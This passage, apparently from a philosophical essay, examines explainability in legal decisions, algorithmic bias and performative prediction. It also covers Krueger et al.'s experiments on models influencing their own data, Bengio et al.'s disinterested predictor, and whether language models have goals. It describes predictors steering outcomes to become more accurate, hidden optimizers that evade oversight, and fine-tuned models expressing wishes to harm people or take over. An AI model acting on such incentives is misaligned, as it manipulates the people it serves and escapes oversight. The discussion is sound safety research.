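Another defence is that human brains are just as opaque as neural networks. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that, under the law, an official is asked for her motivating reasons, the considerations in light of which she acted, rather than for an account of what happened in her brain. A lactose-intolerant person who turns down cake can give her reason by saying that she thinks it contains milk, even if she is wrong about the cake and knows nothing about her neurons.

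They accept that an opaque model's accuracy may sometimes outweigh the loss of reasons for its decisions. But they worry that if such models become common, people will find more and more of public life impossible to understand. This would reverse part of what the sociologist Max Weber called disenchantment, the process by which the world became more explicable.

Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, agree that people cannot attribute motivations to a model, but deny that this prevents it from meeting the legal standard. They argue that the law requires good justifying reasons, and that an official's private motive may have nothing to do with what justifies her decision. People also tend to invent explanations for their behaviour afterwards. If any motivation matters, it is the institution's, which an official has to reconstruct when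 asked to elaborate. They think a black-box model could plausibly meet the standard if its justifications passed something like a Turing test, in which readers compare them with justifications written by people.

Both sides agree that the law calls for reasons that justify a decision rather than a diagram of its causes. They disagree about whether the stated reasons must be the ones that produced the decision. Suppose a public lender uses a deep network that gives Maria a bad score because of her postcode, and a language model then drafts a letter citing her missed payments. The letter gives a legitimate ground for refusal and looks just like one an official would write. But another applicant with the same missed payments and a better postcode gets a loan.

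Sarid and Ben-Zvi can easily object that the lender did not act on the reason it gave. Slosser and Olsen could reply that the lender is applying its stated ground inconsistently, and that they too want institutions to guard against persuasive but false explanations. That is a fair reply, but the institution would have to find out which facts affect its decisions, and it cannot do this by testing how well the letters read. So an explanation must be true of the decision process, but this does not require the model to have a motive.

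A loan officer who gives Maria a reason also makes a commitment. Peters argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people often regulate themselves to fit the reasons they have given, which sometimes makes human decisions more transparent than automated ones. A lender could partly make up for this difference by committing itself to published grounds for refusal, looking for decisions that do not fit them, and correcting those decisions.

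Buijsman suggests people should use opaque systems only in ways that let them explain the final decision without referring to the system's output. For instance, a program might find the documents in Maria's file that a loan officer ought to read, and the officer would then decide for reasons he could state.

Simply having a person check a model's answers can work badly. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews with the help of a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without help. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their original answer in 72% of cases.

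### Justification without motivation

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose that institutions using opaque models should offer justifications instead of explanations. In their view, an effective explanation must give motivating reasons, which current methods cannot do, whereas a justification needs only normative reasons, which count in favour of a decision whether or not they produced it.

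They compare justifying a model's decisions to hearing an appeal. An appeal judge considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what actually motivated her, unless there is evidence of a bribe.

Their strongest criticism of explanation methods concerns consistency. LIME, the method that revealed the husky classifier's reliance on snow, approximates a complex model near a single case with a simple weighted sum. If the boundary between accepted and refused applicants is a curve, the approximation is like a straight line that touches it at one point, which may follow the curve closely there and be far from it elsewhere. The weights that explain one applicant's refusal may therefore be wrong for another applicant.

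Babic and colleagues would instead consider whether the decisions are morally defensible. If a patient asks why he is low on the waiting list for a kidney, the answer should address how much he needs one, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how he compares with other patients. It should also show that race and religion played no part. They conclude that a right to a justification is what really matters to people in his position, not a right to an explanation.

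However, not every explanation needs motivating reasons. The rule about missed payments fully explains the tree's forecast for Maria without giving the tree a motive, and Babic and colleagues themselves favour such simple models where they are practical. For opaque models, they say that motivating reasons are not accessible to us, which is different from saying there are none. If there are none, LIME's failure to find them is not a fault. The problem with LIME is that its account of which inputs made a difference may be wrong.

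We also sometimes need an explanation to tell whether a decision is justified. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent algorithm that allocates kidneys fairly, except that it slightly reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm is not enough to make people trust it. But understanding it is still useful, because someone who looked only at which patients received kidneys could easily miss the flaw.

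In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and refuses treatment to Black patients four times as often as to White patients. This might be defensible if the White patients are sicker, but probably not if the hospital's tests miss illness in Black patients. To find out which is true, somebody has to examine how the hospital measures sickness.

### Intent and effect in discrimination law

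American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company used school diplomas and aptitude tests to select people for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black people at a much higher rate, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that such requirements could violate the Civil Rights Act even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), it held that a claim under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection does require a discriminatory purpose.

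British law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination, but even direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords still found direct discrimination because a man of 61 would have swum free if he had been a woman. We can apply the same test to a model by changing the applicant's sex in the record and seeing whether the output changes.

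Suppose that 20 of the lender's 100 past borrowers belonged to an ethnic minority, and that 12 of those 20 had missed two or more payments, as had 28 of the other 80. If new applicants have similar records, a lender using the tree and its 50% cut-off will refuse 60% of minority applicants and 35% of the others. Anyone can calculate this difference without considering motives. Under a law like the one in *Griggs*, the lender would then have to justify its rule, perhaps by showing how well missed payments predict default.

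An investigator would have to look at the people involved to find out whether the discrimination was intentional. An email might show that a manager chose to use missed payments because they would keep minority applicants out. That would be strong evidence of intent, even if the resulting tree were identical to one another lender built in good faith.

### A case in which the training target mattered

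A model used in American health care disadvantaged Black patients because of what its developers had trained it to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied this commercial algorithm, which helped health systems choose patients for extra care, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They compared its risk scores with the health of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital.

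The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that level, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input. Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because Black patients had less access to care. Ranking patients by an accurate prediction of cost therefore tended to place a Black patient below an equally sick White patient.

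A list of the algorithm's most important inputs would probably not have revealed the problem. Diagnoses and medications are sensible inputs for assessing how much care someone needs, and they also help predict cost. Permutation importance could show how much the score depended on each of them, but not that the score predicted cost rather than illness. Heavy reliance on past spending might have been a clue. The clearest way to find out was to check which outcome the developers had trained the algorithm to predict.

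Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by training new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also simulated a correction to the original algorithm, replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the share of patients above the threshold who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

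Telling patients that the algorithm wanted to save money would have misled them. The bias came much more from its developers' choice of a convenient substitute for medical need than from the mathematical measure of error. For the same reason, Maria might learn a lot from hearing which outcome the lender chose for the tree to predict.

Buijsman discusses transparency schemes that would provide this kind of information. They require organisations to disclose a system's goals, how engineers translated those goals into technical specifications, and how well the system achieves them. The people affected can then object to the whole system without knowing how it works inside. But someone who wants to challenge the reasoning in her own case also needs to know how the system treated her.

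### What the lender could truthfully tell Maria

With the loan tree, the lender can tell Maria about both the system and her own case:

| What the lender could tell her | What it is true of |
|---|---|
| The tree predicts default for anyone with two or more missed payments, and she has three. With one, it would have predicted repayment. It does not use her income. | The trained function |
| Training chose this test because it best separated past borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. Of the 40 with two or more missed payments, 30 defaulted. | The training procedure |
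| The software refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. | The deployed system |
| The lender's managers chose default as the target and 50% as the cut-off because they wanted to avoid making loans that lose money on average. | The people |

The lender could support the last statement with a calculation. Suppose it earns $100 on a typical repaid loan and loses $100 on a typical default. Lending to people with a 75% risk of default would lose $50 per loan on average (0.25 × $100 − 0.75 × $100 = −$50). The lender breaks even when the risk equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which is 100/200, or 50%. If a default cost it $900, the break-even risk would be 100/1,000, or 10%, and it would refuse everybody.

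The lender should also tell Maria what it counts as a default. If it records anyone who was ever 30 days late as a defaulter, the tree predicts late payment, and some of the 30 people recorded as defaulters may have repaid in full. Late payers probably do not cost the lender $100 each, so its argument for the 50% cut-off would fail. Like the developers of the health algorithm, the lender would have trained its model to predict something other than what it cared about.

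This information would give Maria several ways to challenge the refusal. She could check whether her record is correct. If she missed the payments because she was in hospital, she could ask a loan officer to take that into account. She could also point out that 10 of the 40 borrowers with records like hers repaid. Knowing that one missed payment would have been acceptable helps her understand the rule, but it is not useful advice, because she cannot now make the other payments on time.

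If the lender used a deep network instead, it could still tell her about the target, the cut-off and its own motives. It could not state the network's full rule, so it would have to offer an approximation and admit that the approximation might be wrong about her case.

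## Can training for accuracy alone make a model that influences what it predicts?

In the examples so far, the loan tree's forecast determined whether Maria got a loan but did not change how likely she was to repay one. But forecasts can change outcomes. If the lender charged risky borrowers more interest instead of refusing them, the higher payments could push some of them into default. A model that did well by making its forecasts come true would seem to have something like a goal, even if its engineers had trained it only for accuracy.

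### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a theory of predictions that change the outcomes they predict once somebody publishes or acts on them. Such predictions can be self-defeating as well as self-fulfilling. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and may later look wrong, largely because people acted on it.

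Ordinary training assumes that the model does not affect the source of its data. Without that assumption, "the most accurate model" can mean two things. A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when we judge each model on the data it would produce. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes optimality as "inherently a counterfactual statement" because it compares real results with those that other models would have brought about.

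Suppose the lender bases interest rates on its forecasts. Borrowers in one group default 60% of the time when their forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises their default rate by a quarter of a point.

| Forecast | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The stable forecast is 63.3%, which is correct once borrowers have reacted to it. The optimal forecast is 70%, which pushes the default rate up to 65% and so is five points too high. It is still optimal because an outcome is easier to predict the further its probability is from 50%, and here that gain outweighs the effect of the five-point error. Perdomo and colleagues make the same point with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In their example, the optimal model balances its accuracy against the bias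 it induces.

If the lender began with a forecast of 60% and retrained, it would see 62.5% of the group default and adopt that figure, then see 63.1% default, and so on until it reached 63.3%, not 70%. Each time, it would match its forecast to the latest data without considering how a different forecast would have changed the data. Retraining can also give worse results than this. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that look for stable models converge on the one with the highest loss.

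### A forecast that causes a bank run

The difference matters more when two very different forecasts are both correct. Suppose a company publishes its estimate of the chance of a bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the estimate is above one half, depositors panic and a run occurs with probability 0.99. Otherwise, a run occurs with probability 0.10.

Both 99% and 10% are then correct forecasts. We can compare them by expected log loss, which is their average surprise in nats:

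- forecast of 99%: 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 ≈ 0.056 nats
- forecast of 10%: 0.10 × 2.303 + 0.90 × 0.105 ≈ 0.325 nats

Both forecasts are stable, but only the 99% forecast is optimal. Its loss is about a sixth of the other's because a near-certain disaster is easier to predict than an uncertain one. An auditor checking the company's record could not object to either forecast, since the outcomes would match it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a model can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

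Whether a company ends up with the harmful forecast depends on how it uses accuracy to choose a model. Suppose it gives different models to different towns and each year replaces the less accurate ones with copies of the more accurate ones. Models that forecast a 99% chance of a run will tend to take over, because their forecasts cause runs and so turn out to be accurate.

Now suppose the company trains a single model on fixed records from before it published any forecasts, when 10% of banks had runs. On those records, a forecast of 99% has an average loss of 4.15, compared with 0.325 for a forecast of 10%, so the model will learn to forecast 10%. Causing a run can't improve its score, because its forecasts can't change the records.

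A model trained on fixed records can still make a harmful forecast. If the records came from years in which another firm had published a forecast of 99% and 99% of banks had runs, the model would learn to forecast 99%, and its forecast would keep the panic going. But training would have favoured that figure only because it matched the records.

A model that updates after each outcome can reach either 10% or 99%, depending on its starting forecast. If it starts at 40%, few runs will usually follow, and its forecast will move toward 10%. If it starts at 60%, many runs will follow, and its forecast will move toward 99%. The lower loss of the 99% forecast does not affect which figure the model reaches.

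In some situations, no forecast stays correct once it is announced. Suppose an announced chance of an outbreak above 50% leads people to take precautions that reduce the real chance to 10%, while any lower figure leaves it at 80%. Announcing 80% then makes the real chance 10%, and announcing 10% leaves it at 80%. A forecast of exactly 50% has the lowest expected log loss, 0.69, even though the real chance is then 80%. A company that selected models by their accuracy after publication would end up with one that forecast 50%, which would tell people nothing useful.

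### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* illustrates the worry with a story about a forecasting machine, built to be as accurate as possible, that ends up interfering with the world. If the machine forecasts that stocks will rise, for example, investors buy them and they do rise. Demski connects the story to internal optimizers, which are trained models that search among options when they run. One fear is that part of the forecasting machine might learn to make the world easier to predict.

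A model could influence what it predicts in two ways. It could give a worse forecast now to make later forecasts easier. Ordinary gradient training would tend to remove this habit, because it penalizes the current error and gives no credit for the later benefit. Or the model could choose the more convenient of two correct forecasts, as in the bank example. Training would then have no error to correct, so it would not push the model toward or away from the 99% forecast.

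### Experiments on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests which kinds of training lead a model to change its own data. The paper defines an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner that would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and is otherwise hidden. In the bank example, an incentive to cause runs is present whenever depositors read the forecasts. Training on fixed records hides this incentive, while selecting models by how accurate their published forecasts turn out to be reveals it.

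The simplest test gives the model no inputs. At each step, it predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best immediate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first raises its error from 1 to about 1.25 but reduces the other's to zero, so the total falls to about 1.25.

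With ordinary gradient descent, the model almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. It periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The measure of error stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often began making the high predictions.

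In another test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If it defects, it gains half a point immediately but loses a whole point at the next step. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 points per step, while one that always cooperates averages zero. The researchers trained agents only on immediate reward, which should have taught them to defect. Ordinary training did teach them to defect, but population-based training often produced cooperation when the population was large enough and the copying frequent enough.

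Selection over longer periods explains part of this result, but cooperation appeared even when the procedure compared the agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation between an agent's successive choices also contributed. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it now benefits from that earlier choice. A procedure that compares only current rewards can therefore favor cooperation as if the present choice had produced the benefit.

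An experiment using Q-learning with no copying and no weight on later rewards supported this explanation. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent still learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when it started in a favourable state with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without those conditions, it always learned to defect. This shows that the correlation can be enough, but not that it often is.

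Their last experiment simulated a news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click on, and the site used that prediction to choose which article to display. Displaying an article increased the user's interest in similar ones. Users also became more likely to return if the top article interested them, and less likely if it didn't. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning what users liked, by changing what they liked, or by driving away users whose clicks were hard to predict.

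The researchers compared ordinary training with training a population of 20 recommenders, in which copies of the more accurate ones replaced the less accurate ones every 10 steps. Over 20 trials, this copying made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically had only one type of user.

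Displaying an article always had an effect in the simulation, so some change was guaranteed under either method. The evidence for a revealed incentive is the additional change at the same level of accuracy, which appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, the copied learners changed their users less than ordinary ones did. The pattern also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on that mix changing faster than individual interests. We cannot tell from the simulation how strong the effect would be on a real news site.

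Still, the experiments show that training for accuracy can make a model influence what it predicts, and engineers might not notice that they have made this possible. Krueger and colleagues emphasise that a performance measure specifies only the goal, while the learning algorithm helps determine how the model reaches it. A company that tests two versions of a model on live customers and keeps the more accurate one has introduced a small amount of the same kind of selection.

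### Two early remedies

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that improves its surroundings leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. This worked well in the simple tests, where no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time and the population-trained agents behaved much like the ordinary ones, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation made little difference on the simulated news site. The researchers think it was unsuitable there because the copies became different from one another, so a good recommendation in one could be a bad one in another.

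Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke had proposed a different remedy in *Good and safe uses of AI oracles* (2017). An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. For their "counterfactual oracle", a device hides the answer from everyone on a few randomly chosen occasions and later scores it against the outcome. On all other occasions people read the answer, and it receives no score. The oracle can therefore score well only by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

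If 10% of banks have runs when there is no forecast, the oracle should answer 10%. Answering 99% would not improve its score, because an answer can cause a run only if people read it, and answers that people read are not scored. In the outbreak example, it should answer 80%, so people learn what will happen unless they take precautions.

The remedy removes the incentive to influence people, but the oracle's answers can still influence them. Suppose a weak bank has a 70% chance of a run without a forecast. The oracle should answer 70%, but when depositors read this, the chance rises to 99%, so somebody still has to decide whether to publish the answer.

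### The disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, intended to predict agents, plans and the effects of its own answers without choosing answers for their effects. The system is trained to match a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by updating a broad prior on a fixed dataset. The paper calls the predictor disinterested because training does not favor any of the outcomes its answers might bring about.

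They call the central requirement consequence-invariant training. The objective and the rules for updating the model and choosing among saved versions must not favour a predictor because of what its answers cause, or are expected to cause, when people use them. This rules out the company's practice of copying the most accurate bank models from town to town. The predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including whether an announcement would cause a bank run. The company can add what it later observes to the data for a new training run, but cannot use it to reward the current model.

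Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. They consider shuffling possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its shuffled counterpart the same way. In their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and within limits its chance of moving right equals the chance the predictor gives. A predictor could steer the point to position 10 by predicting "probably right" whenever the point was below 10 and "probably left" whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because any pull it exerts toward 10 must come with an equal pull toward −10.

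However, the mathematical requirement would allow steering the point toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they do not analyse. The bank example has no obvious symmetry, since a run and a quiet year are not equally likely under either forecast. The plain requirement not to select models by their consequences therefore seems more useful for the bank example than the mathematical one.

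Another part of the design separates claims from facts in the training data. The data record something as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is recorded as a claim by a particular source. For example, the data would include as a fact that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but not that the Earth is doing so.

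To explain why somebody made a claim, the predictor must consider the possibility that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect this to teach it about the world as well as about what people write, because one fact can explain many claims. Separating the fact that someone made a claim from whether it is true should also make the predictor less likely to adopt goals that people express in the text. It would treat a sentence such as "I must not let them shut me down" as evidence about whoever wrote it rather than as an example to continue.

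In the bank example, the design takes the choice of forecast away from the predictor. If an engineer asks how likely a run would be if the company published 99%, the predictor should output 99%, and if she asks about publishing 10%, it should output 10%. Each question has only one correct answer. A separate program then chooses which forecast to publish, using explicit criteria that people can inspect, such as which one is less likely to cause harm. If no forecast is consistent with its own effects, as in the outbreak example, the program can publish the one that comes closest to being consistent.

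The same program can withhold a forecast if the predictor estimates that publishing it would increase the risk of harm too much. The program measures this increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a run has a 10% chance when the company publishes nothing, its log-odds are −2.2. Publishing a 99% forecast would raise the chance to 99% and the log-odds to 4.6, an increase of 6.8. Publishing a 10% forecast would change neither. A limit of 1, for example, would block the 99% forecast but allow the 10% one.

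### Could a dangerous predictor arise anyway?

This safeguard relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. If training produced a predictor that understated the risk of its answers, the program would let those answers through. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, even by accident.

They consider harms that would require many mistaken safety judgements, all in the same direction. They compare predictors that have about the same loss, meaning that they differ from the correct posterior by about the same amount overall. There are very many ways to be wrong by that amount, and they expect only a tiny share of them to combine into a workable harmful plan. Their theorem puts this as follows:

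chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a thousand. Consequence-invariance is supposed to keep C small, because the training signal doesn't depend on which predictors are dangerous.

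Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 users might require it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10^−20,000. They say this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

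The loan tree shows why independence matters. Suppose somebody changes its forecast for Maria's group from 75% to 5%. The tree now understates the risk of all 40 past borrowers in the group. If these mistakes were independent, each with a probability of one in 100, the probability of them all occurring together would be 10^−80. But one wrong number causes them all. A large network could likewise use the same internal feature for many safety judgements, so one fault might cause thousands of coordinated errors.

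Bengio and colleagues can rightly answer that the theorem still holds, because R is the true share of dangerous predictors however their errors arise. But this leaves the size of R unknown. They call the theorem "algebraic" once we accept the assumption about C, so the argument depends mostly on their reasons for expecting C and R to be small. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the errors that matter for harm lie in directions in which the loss barely changes.

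They suggest testing the claim by deliberately searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, though it could still be false if the search found none. The test matters most at losses as low as a well-trained network's, but it would also be hardest there. Randomly initialised networks almost never have losses that low, so the share of dangerous predictors among those that do would be very difficult to measure.

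Learned search raises a different problem. Training on fixed records cannot distinguish between searching for the forecast that best fits the evidence and searching for the one most likely to come true if published, because both give the same answers when the forecasts don't affect the outcomes. Once forecasts are published, the first search might choose 10% for the bank and the second 99%. The maze agent's training similarly failed to distinguish between seeking doors and seeking red things.

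Part of the reply is that the predictor has to answer a separate question about each possible announcement, and its training can include small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes. An internal search that confused the two criteria would then make errors that training could correct. Bengio and colleagues add that a hidden optimizer must either show up in the system's explanations for its answers or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect the loss to penalise. I find the first part more convincing because it removes the ambiguity that would let such a search go uncorrected. The second part again depends on dangerous patterns being rare.

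Bengio and colleagues' reply does not cover every way knowledge could be hidden. They accept that a network might represent things it cannot put into words, so its explanations might not reveal everything that affects its answers.

The paper also does not address people who misuse an honest predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, several predictors that interact, or agents built around a predictor. Its argument assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the outcome, and that the relevant dangers could be identified using the correct posterior itself. It lists requirements for separating claims from facts but does not yet give a finished method. It reports no experiments.

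### Influence and motivation

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to influence the environment toward a particular outcome. Doctors who predict an illness often want to prevent it, and that desire belongs to the doctors. A bank model that forecasts 99% because its competitors were less accurate has an effect that perhaps nobody wanted.

The simplest of Krueger and colleagues' tests is good evidence that a model can influence its data without a motivation. The learner in that test is two adjustable numbers, its two predictions. When population-based training pushes one of them above 0.5, the learner does not represent the next step or compare possible outcomes. The number is high because learners with a high number had lower errors and the procedure copied them. If a learner this simple can influence its data, influence alone does not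 show that a system has a goal.

To separate the possibilities in the bank example, we can suppose that depositors stop reading forecasts, so that 10% of banks have runs whatever the company publishes.

| System | What it does after the change |
|---|---|
| A fixed model that the company selected for its accuracy after publication | Continues to forecast 99% |
| The same kind of model, with yearly copying of the most accurate | Shifts to 10% over several years, if some models still forecast it |
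| A program that estimates the effect of each possible forecast and publishes the one with the lowest expected loss | Switches to 10% once it has information about the change |

The fixed model has no motivation to cause runs, because it behaves the same when its forecast can no longer cause one. The whole process of publishing, scoring and copying does adapt, so it is an agent by the standard of Kenton and colleagues, as the loan tree and its training procedure are together. On Butlin's account, even the fixed model might be an agent, but only because of how it came about, not how it now works.

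The program in the last row is different because it compares what would happen after each announcement and chooses on that basis, much as the robot chose a route to avoid breaking a vase. Before the depositors changed, "it published 99% because that would make its forecast more accurate" would have been a correct explanation of its choice. People who think desire requires pleasure or consciousness would still deny that the program wanted anything, but it would have a goal in the same sense as the robot does.

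A trained predictor could contain such a comparison even if nobody programmed it. Selecting models by how accurate their forecasts prove after publication would reward this, but training on fixed records would not. To find out whether a particular model has learned one, researchers would need to examine its internal workings or change the effects of its forecasts, because a record of accurate predictions would look the same either way.

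## Do language models trained only to predict text have motivations?

A language model is a prediction model that takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses the example of "The cat sat on the", after which a model gives some probability to "mat" and some to "banana". In training, the software gives the model the start of a real text and adjusts the model's weights to make the word that actually follows more probable. To write something new, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

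A language model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start as base models and then go through post-training, in which people or other models rate their replies and the software makes highly rated replies more likely. If an assistant had motives, they might come from post-training. Like the small loan network, a base model is trained to lower its prediction error, but it is a harder case because of its data. The loan network learned from records of what borrowers did, while a base model learns from text, which people write because they want something, and much of which is about other people who want things.

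### Predicting people who have goals

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, gives an example from the base model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model completed a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's ending, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To give that ending a high probability, a model has to take account of what David wants.

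We can see why training encourages this by imagining a base model trained on many lenders' letters. Cautious loan officers wrote 70% of the letters and refused 90% of applicants like Maria. Officers who earn a commission on every loan wrote the other 30% and refused only 20% of such applicants. If a letter about Maria gives no clue about who wrote it, the model should put the chance of a refusal at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%.

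Suppose the letter opens with a cheerful greeting that appears in half of the commission letters but only 5% of the cautious ones. The chance that the officer earns a commission rises from 30% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.035) = 81%, and the chance of a refusal falls to about 33%. A model that tracks the officer's likely motive will have a lower error than one that always predicts 69%. Its output then depends on the officer's motive, not on a motive of its own.

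Experiments with board games show that text predictors can represent things they were not directly taught. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues (2023) trained only to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. It had no post-training and was never given the rules or shown a board. The researchers then trained probes, which are separate small classifiers whose only input is a network's internal activity. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers had left games beginning with one of Othello's four possible first moves out of the training data, and the model did equally well in those games.

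A probe could pick up information that the network never uses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a further test that addresses this. Researchers changed the model's internal activity to indicate a white piece on a square that held a black one, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

So Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, but this does not show that it wants to win. It learned to give high probabilities to legal moves. Similarly, representing the players' skill would help a model trained on records of chess games predict their moves. After several poor moves by White, the most accurate forecast may be another blunder. Someone who took Dennett's intentional stance and assumed that the model wanted to win would then expect the wrong move from it. The Leela chess network discussed earlier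 is different, because it learned to predict the choices of a search for winning moves.

There are at least four positions on what follows for motivation:

| Position | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It only simulates | Represents other people's goals and has none | The same, but one character appears much more often |
| The character has goals | The network has none, but the characters it writes do | The Assistant character has fairly stable goals |
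| Desires are whatever best explains behaviour | Has desires if they explain its output well | The same test, with a better chance of passing |
| Agents form their own purposes | Only predicts, so is not an agent | Not yet an agent |

### Simulation without goals

Marks and colleagues credit earlier versions of the first position to several writers, including janus, known for the 2022 essay *Simulators*, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who wrote about role play in 2023. In the version that Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, the network is like a neutral simulation engine that doesn't use its characters to pursue goals of its own, just as the laws of physics don't use people to pursue goals.

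This fits the lenders' letters well. With the same weights, the model writes refusals for cautious officers and approvals for officers on commission. If it wanted loans to go through, we would expect it to lean toward approval whoever the writer was. Only prediction is constant across the letters, which returns us to the earlier question of whether the training objective is also the trained model's own objective.

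But imitating the pursuit of a goal can amount to pursuing it. Simulating a chess move, unlike simulating a storm, produces the real thing. If software sends the model's letters to real applicants, those written in the voice of a loan officer on commission will get more loans approved, just as the officer would have. In a longer task, the model might also have to respond to setbacks as the officer would, by trying another argument when the first one fails. It would then be hard to say what the imitation lacks that real pursuit of the goal has.

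A defender could answer that the goal lasts only as long as the text that calls for it. If someone replaces the greeting with a stern one, the model does nothing to get its approval back. The defender could also point out that the base model outputs only probabilities, and other software chooses a word and sends the letter. That is a good reason to attribute the pursuit to the whole running system rather than the trained function, as with the loan tree and its cut-off, but it does not show that the running system has no goal.

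Describing a model as role-playing is also problematic, because literal role play requires a player who intends to pretend, as an actor playing Othello does. If the model has no goals, it cannot play a role in that sense, and "role play" can only mean that its output resembles what a certain character would write. Dung and Thormann (2026) complain that researchers use this vocabulary to describe models in many different and possibly contradictory ways.

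### Goals that belong to the character

Marks and colleagues think that it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but that it makes sense to attribute them to the characters it writes. Linda and David are such characters, and so is "the Assistant", whose lines the model writes in a conversation with a user. On this view, base models learn to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. In a shorter statement of the view, Anthropic calls a model's performance of the Assistant before post-training "pure roleplay" and says that this basic picture still holds after post-training.

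Marks and colleagues' main evidence concerns what assistants learn from odd training examples. When researchers train a model to write insecure computer code, it sometimes starts to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code. In a strict version of the idea, each training example works like evidence about who the Assistant is.

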